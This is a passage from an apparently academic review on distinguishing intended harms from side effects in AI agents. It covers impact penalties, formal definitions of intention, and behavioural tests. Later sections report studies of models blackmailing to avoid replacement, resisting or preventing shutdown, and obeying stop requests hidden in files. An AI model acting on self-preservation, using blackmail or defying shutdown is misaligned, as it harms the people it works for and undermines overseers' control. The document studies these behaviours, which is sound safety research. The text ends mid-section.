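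Turner and colleagues' penalty is also relevant to power-seeking, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) incorporates their paper. They penalise gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids shutdown can do more than one that people have switched off. When Krakovna and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty with inaction as the baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the off switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. But the simplest version of Turner and colleagues' method, which compares options one step at a time, failed their own shutdown test. Shutdown was still a step away, so disabling the switch immediately looked almost the same as disabling it a moment later.

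Most of this work used toy worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues say that exact relative reachability is impractical in anything more complex. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the alternative goals with scores from a group of overseers.

### Removing the AI's reason to interfere

Another approach tries to remove the agent's motive for influencing something, without trying to prevent side effects on it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) consider parts of the world they call *delicate*, such as a person's political beliefs. We struggle to specify what we want for these parts, and deliberate influence can easily damage them. Farquhar and colleagues generalise Everitt and colleagues' redesign of the recommender. Instead of rewarding the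 right beliefs, they train the agent on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part, which removes its instrumental control incentive over that part.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The redesigned agent evaluates its options as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Under that assumption, pushing the person gains it nothing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, so it can benefit from an accident that it had no incentive to cause.

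In the plant example, a penalty of 10 for harming the residents stops the AI in version (b), which gains only 0.1, but not the AI in version (c), which gains 80. By contrast, treating the residents' health as delicate stops the AI in (c), however high the stakes, but not the AI in (b).

The method makes the AI more indifferent, so that it doesn't care about people's health even as a means. This also removes motives that can protect people. If the residents worked at the plant, an ordinary AI would have a reason to keep them healthy enough to come to work, while the redesigned one would plan as if they always came.

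Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They tested the method in a simulated service that recommends articles, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the change in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat.

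### Indifferent developers

The word "indifference" has another use in this field that is easy to confuse with this one. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable, and one of its categories is "willful indifference". It covers developers who expect their AI to do serious harm and allow it as a side effect of pursuing something like profit or influence. In the plant example, this would be a company that read the reports about the river and kept the plant running.

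We can't infer what an AI is doing from its developer's indifference. In Critch and Russell's story for this category, a company called X-corp has an automated system that tries out changes to its product to attract more users. The system arrives at a strategy of getting existing users to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds a convenient time to change such a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds no fault, because nobody can make sense of the system. The company's managers tolerate the harm as a side effect, but the system, if it is pursuing anything, is using the users' problems to get more users.

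## Whether the distinction survives in expected-utility maximisers

An *expected-utility maximiser* is an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value. Given a fast plan worth 100 and a clean plan worth 99.9, it compares the two numbers and picks the fast plan. A sceptic can argue that nothing is a means or a side effect for such an agent, because everything it causes goes into the same sum.

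### The argument that there are only effects

A maximiser scores each option by its expected utility, written here with P for probability and U for utility:

> EU(option) = sum of P(outcome, given the option) × U(outcome)

An outcome here is a complete description of how things turn out. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, for example, assign utilities to whole worlds, not to single events within them. In the plant example, the outcome of the fast plan includes the output, the poisoned river and the dead residents, and the AI assigns a single number to the whole outcome. It then takes the option with the highest total. It never sorts the contents of an outcome into what it was aiming for and what came with it. The sceptic concludes that the deaths and the output have the same standing, and that "side effect" is a term onlookers add.

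The ecologist Garrett Hardin thought that, in systems in general, side effects "no more deserve the adjective 'side' than does the 'principal' effect" (quoted in Meadows, 2015, *Thinking in Systems*). In his view, people use the term for effects they hadn't foreseen or don't want to think about.

Philosophers have a similar puzzle about rational people. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, sets out three claims that each seem true but can't all be:

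- A fully rational agent can foresee an important side effect without intending it.
- If a rational agent considers such a side effect and acts anyway, it has decided to bring the side effect about.
- An agent intends whatever it decides to do.

The claim about deciding is especially hard to deny when the agent is a maximiser. Bratman defended a version of it for people, and *Contrastive Intentions* (Peet 2023) gives one of Bratman's reasons. Someone who weighs an action against its consequences piecemeal, instead of comparing whole scenarios, can lose track of their total utility and choose badly, a mistake a maximiser never makes.

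Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz reply that a rational agent need only *believe* that the side effect will follow, and Harman adds that leaving side effects out of decisions saves mental effort. Rozeboom disagrees, and imagines a father who can't both go to a job interview and pick up his child from school. If the father decides to go to the interview but treats leaving the child at school as a mere prediction, he hasn't settled the question that was troubling him.

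Rozeboom instead denies that we intend everything we decide on. A decision ends a deliberation, so it has to include the drawbacks that made the agent hesitate, whereas an intention guides what the agent thinks about and does next. The father has decided to leave his child at school, but he has no reason to make sure the child stays there, so he can accept if a neighbour offers to help.

This solution suits a maximiser quite well. It chooses the whole outcome, including the residents' deaths, but that doesn't determine whether it will keep working to bring those deaths about.

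### What an intervention shows

We can't answer that question from the total, because different reasons can add up to the same number. Suppose the AIs in versions (b) and (c) each value their harmful plan at 100 and the best alternative at 20. If we keep the residents healthy without changing the AI's action, the AI in (b) still values the plan at 100, but the AI in (c) values it at only 20, because healthy residents can get the plant closed.

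The distinction therefore lies in how the score would change under an intervention, so it exists even though, as the sceptic says, the calculation contains no label for it. We can work out that change from the agent's beliefs about what its actions cause and its way of valuing outcomes, both of which it already needs to calculate expected utilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner rely on the agent being a maximiser, because this lets them work out what it would have done if its action had made no difference to the outcome in question. In this respect, the dependence test is easier to apply to a maximiser than to a person.

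The sceptic's better objection is that the distinction may depend on how a utility function values impossible situations. An intervention may describe such a situation, for example a payout for a plane that never exploded. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton asks whether a utility function that covers these situations contains hidden causal information. Suppose the fast plan always kills the residents. Two utility functions could assign the same value to every possible outcome but different values to the impossible one in which the fast plan leaves the residents alive. Both would lead to the same choices, but the deaths would be a means under one and a side effect under the other.

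This objection works against an agent whose values are just a list of scores for the outcomes it expects. It is weaker against an AI that values output minus costs, because the same rule also assigns a value to the outcome where the AI follows the fast plan and the residents live. Once an engineer offers a filter that would save them, that outcome becomes possible, so the AI must assign it a value to choose.

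### A small benefit from the deaths

A harder test for the dependence test is a harm that helps the AI a little. Suppose that the fast plan produces 100 units of output and kills everyone in the town. The dead no longer use water, which saves the AI 0.3 in costs, so the plan is worth 100.3. The slow plan produces 90 and kills nobody. The formal definition of intention in causal models looks for a minimal set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the slow plan at least as good as the fast one:

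- With an output of 100 guaranteed, the slow plan is worth 100, which is still less than 100.3.
- With the deaths guaranteed, it is worth 90.3, also less than 100.3.
- With both guaranteed, it is worth 100.3, which is enough.

Nothing in the example is random, so there is only one setting to check. The output and the deaths satisfy the condition only together, so the pair is minimal and the AI intends the deaths. This is surprising, because the fast plan would have won by 10 even if the residents had never used any water.

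Now suppose that the slow plan also saves 0.5 in wear on the machines, which makes it worth 90.5. Guaranteeing the output raises that to 100.5, which is more than 100.3, so the output now satisfies the condition by itself. Guaranteeing only the deaths raises it to 90.8. No minimal set includes the deaths, so the AI doesn't intend them. It still chooses the same plan, kills the same people and gets the same amount of water as before, because the only change is that the plan it rejects would wear the machines out more slowly.

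Guaranteeing the output removes the main difference between the plans, leaving only the 0.3 that the deaths save and any other advantages of the slow plan. If the 0.3 is larger than those advantages, the deaths count as intended. If the plans don't differ in any other way, a benefit of a millionth would be enough to make the deaths count as intended.

The definition does show whether the AI would still choose the fast plan if the slow one produced just as much. With the saving on wear, an engineer who raised the slow plan's output to 100 would save the town. Without that saving, the AI would still prefer the fast plan by 0.3, so the engineer would also have to find the AI some water. But that choice depends on every difference between the plans, so it is a poor guide to how much the AI gains from the deaths.

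### Adding value and deciding the choice

"The AI killed them for their water" could mean that the deaths *added value* (the plan would have been worth less without them) or that they *decided the choice* (the AI would have chosen something else without the value they added).

In both versions of the water example, the deaths add 0.3 to the value of the fast plan but do not decide the choice, because the fast plan is worth 100 without them and the slow plan is worth 90 or 90.5. The 0.3 can decide the choice only if the slow plan is worth between 100 and 100.3. If the slow plan were worth 100.1, for example, the AI would choose the fast plan at 100.3, but it would choose the slow plan if the water were worthless.

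| Slow plan | Value of slow plan | Value the deaths add to the fast plan | Did the deaths decide the choice? | Formal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces 90 | 90 | 0.3 | No | Intended |
| Produces 90 and saves 0.5 in wear | 90.5 | 0.3 | No | Not intended |
| Produces 100.1 | 100.1 | 0.3 | Yes | Intended |

When values add up, as they do here, a harm that decides the choice always counts as intended, because guaranteeing the same harm under the alternative is enough to remove the chosen option's advantage. A harm that adds value without deciding the choice may or may not count as intended.

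To explain why the residents died, we should look at what decided the AI's choice. If the slow plan produces only 90 units, they died for 10 extra units of output. The added value also matters for predicting what the AI will do next. An AI that gains 0.3 from a dead town will choose the lethal one of two equally productive ways to run the plant, and that small gain could also decide a later, closer choice.

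Peet's theory of intention helps separate these questions. In his main example, a billionaire offers Ben $3 million to pump poisonous gas into a house. Ben starts pumping, discovers a family inside and reluctantly carries on for the money. Peet argues that an intention can be relative to an alternative. Ben intends to kill the family *rather than* stop pumping, but he does not intend to kill them rather than let them live, since he would keep pumping without killing them if he could.

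The AI that gains 0.3 from the water differs from Ben in this respect. It prefers the fast plan with the residents dead, at 100.3, to the same plan with them alive, at 100. The slow plan has no effect on this comparison, so wear on the machines can't change the answer. (Peet thinks that an intention also involves a commitment, which a preference does not. A maximiser, though, acts on whichever available option it ranks highest.)

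### Deaths on a large scale

Small benefits like this are common. The residents of a town use water, occupy land and complain about the plant, but they also repair its machines and buy its products. These effects are very unlikely to cancel out exactly. If an AI's goal requires resources on a planetary scale, the death of most of humanity is even more likely to affect how well it achieves that goal.

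Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only if it lies on a causal path to the agent's utility. This excludes Bob's destruction of the car, but it will rarely exclude mass death. If people are useful to the AI on balance, their deaths are a loss it accepts, and are unintended. If the AI is slightly better off without them, whether their deaths count as intended can depend on something as irrelevant as wear on the machines.

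An AI that never considered the water doesn't intend the deaths for the sake of the water, but a very capable planner probably would have considered it. So for large harms, the formal definition, like the foresight test, can count more harm as intended when an agent predicts more.

A large-scale goal also makes the definition harder to apply. To tell whether an agent intended an outcome, we may have to search many sets of outcomes, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suspect that the general problem is intractable. They expect it to be manageable in practice because an agent's utility usually depends on only a few outcomes. That is plausible for a surgeon, but less so for an AI with a large-scale goal, because almost everything affects that goal.

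### Which variables and which alternatives

The analyst's choice of nodes also matters here. The water example had separate nodes for output and water costs. Suppose the analyst instead combines them into a single node for profit. The slow plan produces 90 and saves nothing on wear, but guaranteeing the profit of 100.3 makes it as good as the fast plan. Profit alone therefore satisfies the condition, and the AI no longer counts as intending the deaths.

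The result would be the same if the deaths were worth 12 instead of 0.3. As long as the fast plan also produces more output, guaranteeing the profit is always enough, even though guaranteeing the deaths alone never is. So an analyst who combines the two could hide a very large motive for killing.

The list of alternatives matters just as much. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. Each life is worth 10 to him, the shoes are worth 10.5, and the effort of saving anyone takes away 1. He saves George, which is worth 9, because saving Tom and Jim is worth only 8.5. If we compare this only with doing nothing, he intends to save George but not to keep his shoes clean. If we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, he intends both, because he would have saved the two men, for a value of 19, if that didn't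 ruin his shoes.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think that, besides the default, the list should often contain whatever society regards as the moral choice. They accept that people may disagree about the right model. This seems reasonable for moral judgements, where we want to assess the man's treatment of Tom and Jim. In the plant example, the clean plan belongs on the list for the same reason.

Even with a fixed list, two versions of the definition can disagree. Take the slow plan that saves 0.5 in wear, and add the option of shutting the plant down, which is worth 0:

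- Ward and colleagues require the condition to hold for at least one alternative, and their wording suggests checking minimality separately for each. With output guaranteed, shutting down is worth 100, which is less than 100.3, so it takes both the output and the deaths to match the fast plan. The AI intends the deaths.
- Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the fast plan with whichever alternative is best once the outcomes are guaranteed, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) does the same. With output guaranteed, the best alternative is the slow plan, at 100.5. The output is enough by itself, and the AI does not intend the deaths.

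So the AI's motive appears to depend on a technical detail that, in both papers, seems to have been chosen without this kind of case in mind.

For a maximiser, one alternative is less arbitrary than the others. If we want to know why it killed the residents, we can compare its plan with the best option that would have spared them, since it would have taken that option if every lethal one had been unavailable. (The runner-up among all its options won't always do, because it may be another lethal plan.)

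### More than one sufficient reason

Counting a harm as sought only if it decided the choice might avoid these problems, but this test fails when either of two benefits would have been enough to decide it. Suppose the deaths are worth 12, because they free land as well as water. The fast plan is then worth 112, against 90 for the slow plan. It would still win without the benefit from the deaths, at 100, or without the extra output, at 102. Neither benefit decided the choice, but it would be absurd to say that the AI had no reason for it.

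This is the problem of the bomber who wants two people dead and would have planted his bomb to kill either one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar case. Someone diverts a runaway trolley to save five people, knowing that it will kill a man on the side track who is about to blow up ten others. Either saving the five or stopping the man would have been reason enough to divert it. Their definition implies that the agent intends both to save the five and to kill the man, which seems right.

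With two reasons whose values add up, the formal definition counts a harm as intended in either of two situations:

- The benefit from the harm would have been enough to justify the plan without the other reason.
- The other reason would not have been enough without the harm.

The deaths worth 12 meet the first condition, and so do the deaths worth 0.3 when the slow plan has no advantages of its own. Both get the same result under the definition, even though the first benefit is forty times as large as the second.

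### Measuring how much the harm contributed

A measure of degree could separate these cases, but most existing ones measure something else. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, each voter in an 11–0 vote has a responsibility of 1/(1 + 5), or one sixth, because five others would have to change sides before that voter's choice mattered. If we treat the AI's reasons like votes, the deaths score one half whether they are worth 0.3 or 12, because in both cases we have to remove only the extra output before the deaths decide the choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness depends on how much more likely the agent made the harm, with a discount if avoiding it would have been burdensome, but it does not depend on what the harm was for.

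*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) offers a measure that doesn't require a utility function. An analyst models the agent's situation as a set of states, with probabilities for where each action leads. A program then finds the policies that would make the harmful state most and least likely, and works out where the agent's actual policy falls between them. This position is the intention quotient, which *Towards Responsible AI* also uses. If the AI could have made the residents' deaths anywhere from 0% to 100% likely, and its policy made them 95% likely, its quotient is 0.95.

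The AIs in (b) and (c) could both score 0.95, one because the waste usually kills people and the other because it was trying to kill them. *Towards Responsible AI* claims only to find evidence of intent, because it doesn't model the agent's beliefs or reasoning.

A more direct measure is the *share* of the plan's advantage that comes from the harm:

> share = (EU of the plan − EU of the plan with the harm prevented) ÷ (EU of the plan − EU of the best harmless alternative)

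"Prevented" means we stop the harm and otherwise leave the plan alone. If the share is 100% or more, the harm determined the choice.

| Case | Value the harm adds | Advantage over the alternative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version (b), with a filter that leaves output at 20 | 0 | 80 | 0% |
| Water worth 0.3, slow plan worth 90 | 0.3 | 10.3 | 2.9% |
| Water worth 0.3, slow plan worth 90.5 | 0.3 | 9.8 | 3.1% |
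| Water and land worth 12, slow plan worth 90 | 12 | 22 | 55% |
| Version (c), where leaving the residents alone is worth 20 | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| Water worth 0.3, slow plan worth 100.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 150% |

This deals with wear on the machines, which now raises the share only from 2.9% to 3.1%. It also gives very different results for benefits of 0.3 and 12.

A large share doesn't mean that the AI has a strong motive. The highest share in the table belongs to an AI that gains only 0.3 from the deaths, and supplying that much water from elsewhere would remove its reason to kill. In version (c), the share is smaller but the AI gains 80. Someone who wants to prevent the harm therefore needs to know how much the AI gains from it as well as the share. A share of zero doesn't mean that the AI is safe, since the AI in version (b) kills people without gaining anything from their deaths.

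The share also depends on which alternative the plan is compared with. If the alternative is shutting the plant down, the deaths that save 0.3 in water account for only 0.3% of the fast plan's advantage. And the shares of different events need not add up to 100%. In version (c), the residents' illness, the collapse of their campaign and the plant staying open each have a share of 100%, because the plan fails if any of them is missing.

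The measure does worst when one harm can substitute for another. Suppose the AI poisons a reservoir that supplies both the residents and a government inspector, and either the residents' illness or the inspector's would keep the plant open. Preventing only one of these illnesses would leave the plant open, so each has a share of zero. Yet the AI poisoned the reservoir only to make people ill, and the formal definition correctly counts both illnesses as intended.

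One solution is to treat the two illnesses as a single harm, which has a share of 100%. Another is to add them one at a time, in each possible order, and average what each contributes, as the Shapley value does in game theory. Whichever illness comes first adds 80 and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. But this method requires a value for every combination of events, including some that the AI may believe are impossible.

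## Testing motives by changing the situation

Calculating what an AI gains from a harm requires knowing its utility function, which nobody can read off a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition of intention that uses only the system's behaviour. It formalises a simple experiment in which one guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the system behaves differently. If the residents in the plant example have already fallen ill from something else, the AI in version (c) no longer has a reason to poison them, while the AI in version (b) still has the same reason to run the process that makes the waste.

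### The behavioural definition

The definition treats a system as a *policy oracle*, written Γ, which assigns a policy to every version of the situation that an experimenter could set up. If M is a causal model of the situation as it stands, Γ(M) is the policy π that the system actually follows. The system *behaviourally intends* an outcome if the outcome belongs to a minimal set of events, Y, for which:

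> Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with Y fixed in W as π would have made it)

As before, W lists the settings in which we hold each event fixed, and it must be minimal. In words, the system acts differently once the outcome is guaranteed. The model needs no utility nodes, and it represents the world as it is, regardless of what the system believes.

Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the one based on beliefs and utilities under two assumptions:

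- The system is *robustly optimal*, which means that its policy maximises its expected utility whatever the experimenter changes.
- The system keeps to π only if π is strictly better than the alternative, so a tie is enough to make it switch.

The proof starts from the fact that guaranteeing what π would have caused anyway doesn't change the value of π. If an optimal system now switches to another policy, that policy must be at least as good as π, which is the condition in the original definition. Conversely, if an alternative has become strictly better than π, an optimal system has to switch. If the alternative has only become as good as π, an optimal system could keep π, but under the second assumption it switches.

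That assumption matters because if poisoning the town uses none of the AI's resources, the AI in version (c) has no reason to stop once the residents are ill. An observer would then wrongly conclude that it never wanted them ill. A tester can avoid this mistake by making the poisoning use a small amount of the AI's resources.

Robust optimality is much rarer. Ward and colleagues admit that their definition could ascribe intentions to anything that adapts. Under it, a thermostat behaviourally intends to warm the room because it switches the heating off if the room is already warm. They think the definition is more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent.

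### Coins and bananas

Ward and colleagues applied the test to systems that are now several generations old. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of each level and has to collect a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of an agent that had trained only on normal levels, it still went to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. Another agent, which had trained on levels with the coin in many different places, stopped heading for the end when it was given a coin at the start, so it did intend to get the coin.

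On normal levels, the two agents would have looked the same. But the test shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's journey. Showing that it was no part of the reason would require checking every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible.

They also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

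In another trial, the experimenters told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana. If the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. This control shows that GPT-4 wasn't just reacting to the name of a fruit. *Position* (2026), a paper on the need for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, similarly recommends checking that an intervention changes the behaviour in question more than it changes closely related behaviour.

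The test also detected an intermediate step. When GPT-4 expected the user to say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the conversation towards monkeys, then moved on once the user had said "monkey".

### A sentence that changed too much

In one trial that went wrong, a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making an explosive, and it did. The experimenters then added a sentence in which the user named the explosive and claimed to already know how to make it, and GPT-4 refused. Because GPT-4 changed its behavior once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the definition implies that it had translated the text *in order to* teach the user to make explosives.

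Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. If so, it was like the nephew who ran over a pedestrian without realising it was his uncle, and the teaching was unintentional. Or GPT-4 may have known already, and naming the explosive made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. The researchers allow that the teaching may have been intentional in that case.

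The second conclusion seems to claim more than the test shows. If GPT-4 had wanted the user to learn about explosives, the user's claim would have removed a reason to translate without supplying a reason to refuse. The refusal suggests that the sentence introduced an objection. One could check this by naming the explosive without claiming that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the name would be the cause.

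In a causal model, an intervention changes one event and whatever follows from it. A sentence added to a prompt to change the situation can also reveal a fact, set a tone or hint at what the experimenter wants, and a language model may respond to any of these.

### Four changes and what they predict

The same approach can be extended to other changes. For the plant example, four seem most useful:

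| What the tester changes | If the harm is a means | If the harm is a side effect | Innocent explanation that can mimic a motive for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is already secured: the residents are ill from something else. | The AI stops poisoning them. | The AI carries on. | News of the illness makes the AI cautious, so it stops. |
| The harm is blocked: a filter catches the waste without slowing production. | The AI tries to defeat the filter or drops the plan. | The AI leaves the filter alone and carries on. | The AI wrongly thinks that the filter slows production. |
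| A clean process gives the same output. | The AI refuses it, because healthy residents could close the plant. | The AI has no objection to it. | The AI distrusts the new process, or switching is a nuisance. |
| The goal is already met: the plant has filled its last order. | The AI stops, unless the harm also serves another goal. | The AI stops. | Nobody made it clear that the order was the last. |

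The tester should make the clean process slightly better than the old one, because an indifferent AI wouldn't otherwise prefer it. The process should not come with the irrevocable licence, because that would also satisfy the AI in version (c). A tester who doesn't know what the harm is for can make several offers, each with a different benefit, and see which one the AI takes.

The last change can reveal harm that the AI wants for its own sake or for some further purpose, such as lasting power. It can't distinguish harm that is a means to the AI's goal from harm that is a side effect, because both stop when there is nothing left to produce. It also works only if the goal can be completed, which rules out an AI that wants as much output as possible.

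Innocent-looking behaviour can also mislead. An AI that needs the residents to be ill may leave the filter alone because it sees no way to bypass it.

### Blackmail and the threat of replacement

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of *agentic misalignment*. In one fictional scenario, a model working for a company discovered that someone there planned to replace it and was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a separate scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", models could kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert.

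Blackmail is clearly a means to some further end, since it works only by changing what the victim does. To find out what that end was, the study varied whether the model's goal conflicted with the company's plans and whether the company was going to replace the model. Models sometimes blackmailed people when the threat of replacement was the only pressure, which suggests that they were protecting themselves and not just an assigned goal.

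Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain in *Propensity Inference* (2026) why such comparisons can mislead. Researchers often adjust a scenario until the bad behaviour appears. If the behaviour becomes rarer when they then remove the threat, the threat may not have been the cause. Removing something irrelevant might have had the same effect, just as a golfer who has the best round of a tournament will probably do worse the next day.

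To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted their scenarios using random combinations of conditions and randomly chosen models. They then varied twelve features independently across 11 scenarios and 23 models, in over 600,000 runs. Six of the features were *strategic*, meaning they affected how much a model with goals of its own would gain by misbehaving. These included a conflict of goals, a threat to the AI and whether the misbehaviour would work. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. They measured effects as changes in odds, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a rise from 33% to 50%.

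The strategic features explained about half of what all twelve features explained together. A stated goal or a conflict of goals raised the rate of misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. Threats had a less consistent effect.

Whether the misbehaviour would work made little difference. This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to the dependence test, because an agent that does something only as a means should do it less when it can't achieve anything. Järviniemi and colleagues treat the result as some evidence that the models were not mainly driven by consequences. But they didn't measure whether the models had noticed that the act would fail, and the scenarios usually made this less obvious than the threats and conflicts.

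The study also found a large effect with a plausible innocent explanation. In one scenario, a user told an assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. The newest Claude models tested almost always complied when there was no conflict of goals, but when there was one, they often held back the email and asked the user for clarification. The study counted this as misbehaviour, but checking with the user may be a sensible response to a tense situation.

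Anthropic's later explanation of the blackmail gives strategy a smaller role. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) argues that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, which did not prepare it to act on its own with software tools. On this account, the model took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act.

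One of their tests changed the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 often misbehaved when it was called Claude, but it behaved much worse under other names. The name doesn't affect what the sabotage would achieve, so the difference is hard to explain as strategy. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But a model that is playing a part may still choose its actions as means to an end within the story.

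### Why models resist being switched off

The research organisation Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out why, mainly using Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away:

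| What the instructions required | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown if a warning comes | 84% |
| Allow it, and put this above every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. With the clearest instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The Google DeepMind researchers concluded that it had been unclear to the models which instruction took priority, and that the set-up provides little evidence of a drive to survive.

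Palisade also tried stricter instructions, with less success. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, these mostly reduced the resistance but did not end it, and Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade suggested survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as explanations, but thought these couldn't account for everything. When the Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own test, it worked less well than their wording. They took this as further evidence that the models were very sensitive to wording.

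The last result in the table is the most informative. An AI that wanted to survive for its own sake would have as much reason to resist shutdown after the maths problems as before them. Gemini complied every time once the problems were done, so it had probably resisted earlier in order to finish them.

The threat to wipe the model is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers added it only to instructions that had already produced full compliance. A model with a mild wish to survive might obey an emphatic order but act on the wish when the order was vague. Detecting such a wish would require adding the threat to the instructions that produced 84% compliance, where the rate could more easily fall. The researchers accept that a mild preference for survival is possible.

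People also disagree about how reassuring this explanation is. The coffee-fetching robot has no survival drive either, but it still resists being switched off. If AIs can work out in each task that shutdown would stop them from finishing, they may resist it in a great many tasks without ever valuing survival. But if the motive comes from the task, a clear instruction may be enough to override it, whereas a goal that the model carried from task to task would be harder to control. The experiments show that clear instructions worked on these models in this setting, but not whether they would work on a system that plans further ahead.

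*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises a related problem about deception, using the philosopher Donald Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely makes sense of an action and the reason for which someone acted. If a prompt supplies a goal, that goal may be enough to explain the deception without assuming that the model has a goal of its own. According to the paper, no known experiment has shown deception to come from a model's own goal.

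Two other experiments are meant to rule out the task as an explanation. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes one in which a model decides whether to upgrade software, sometimes as the system in use and sometimes as its proposed replacement. The experimenters infer a bias towards self-preservation if the model invents costs of switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement. The design is neat because only the model's role changes. But a model might just argue for whichever side it is given, so it would help to have it argue for a system other than itself.

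Fortune (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of another model, with which it had a history of friendly dealings, in 99.7% of trials. One of the researchers told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. A Google DeepMind team had found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared without that emphasis. Real or imitated loyalty to the other model might explain the result, but a desire to finish an assigned task explains it less well.

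### Shutdown requests to current models

A model may also ignore a shutdown request because it suspects the request is fake. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of unfinished work and let seven recent models verify each request's digital signature. In 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on a set of software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate for any one set, 11.7% on the command-line tasks.

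In a smaller set of trials without the signature check, non-compliance was usually much higher. On the command-line tasks it was 47.5% for Qwen, 29.1% for Kimi K3 and 23.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5, which had complied every time when the check was available. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell slightly, from 8.5% with the check to 6.7% without it. The check came with instructions that listed stopping as an available action, so uncertainty about the sender may not explain the whole difference.

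Some caution about requests is useful. When Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorised stop requests in files that the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none.

Doubt about the sender can't explain every refusal. On the developer conversations, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi verified one request but asked for a delay because its finished work was "complete and unsubmitted". In 12% to 26% of non-compliant responses across the three sets of tasks, the models said that the task took priority. But a stated reason may not be the real one, and about half of the non-compliant responses on the software repairs gave no reason.

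If the models resisted in order to finish, they might resist more near the end, when little work remains. DeepSeek's resistance rate on the software repairs rose from 1.6% early in the record to 6.1% late in it. But Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it became less suspicious of the requests. So "resistance to shutdown" seems to cover at least two different things, even among these seven models. Uuk and colleagues reviewed studies of older models and rated the evidence for self-preservation as only "weakly plausible", because it comes from few studies or narrow experiments.

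### Reversing the consequences

The clearest recent evidence that a model did something wrong for the sake of its consequences comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026). Models had to label 18 transcripts as "compliant" or "non-compliant". In each one, another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". In the standard version, the models were told that transcripts with this label would be used as negative examples in training, to discourage similar refusals. In the reversed version, the label "compliant" had that effect.

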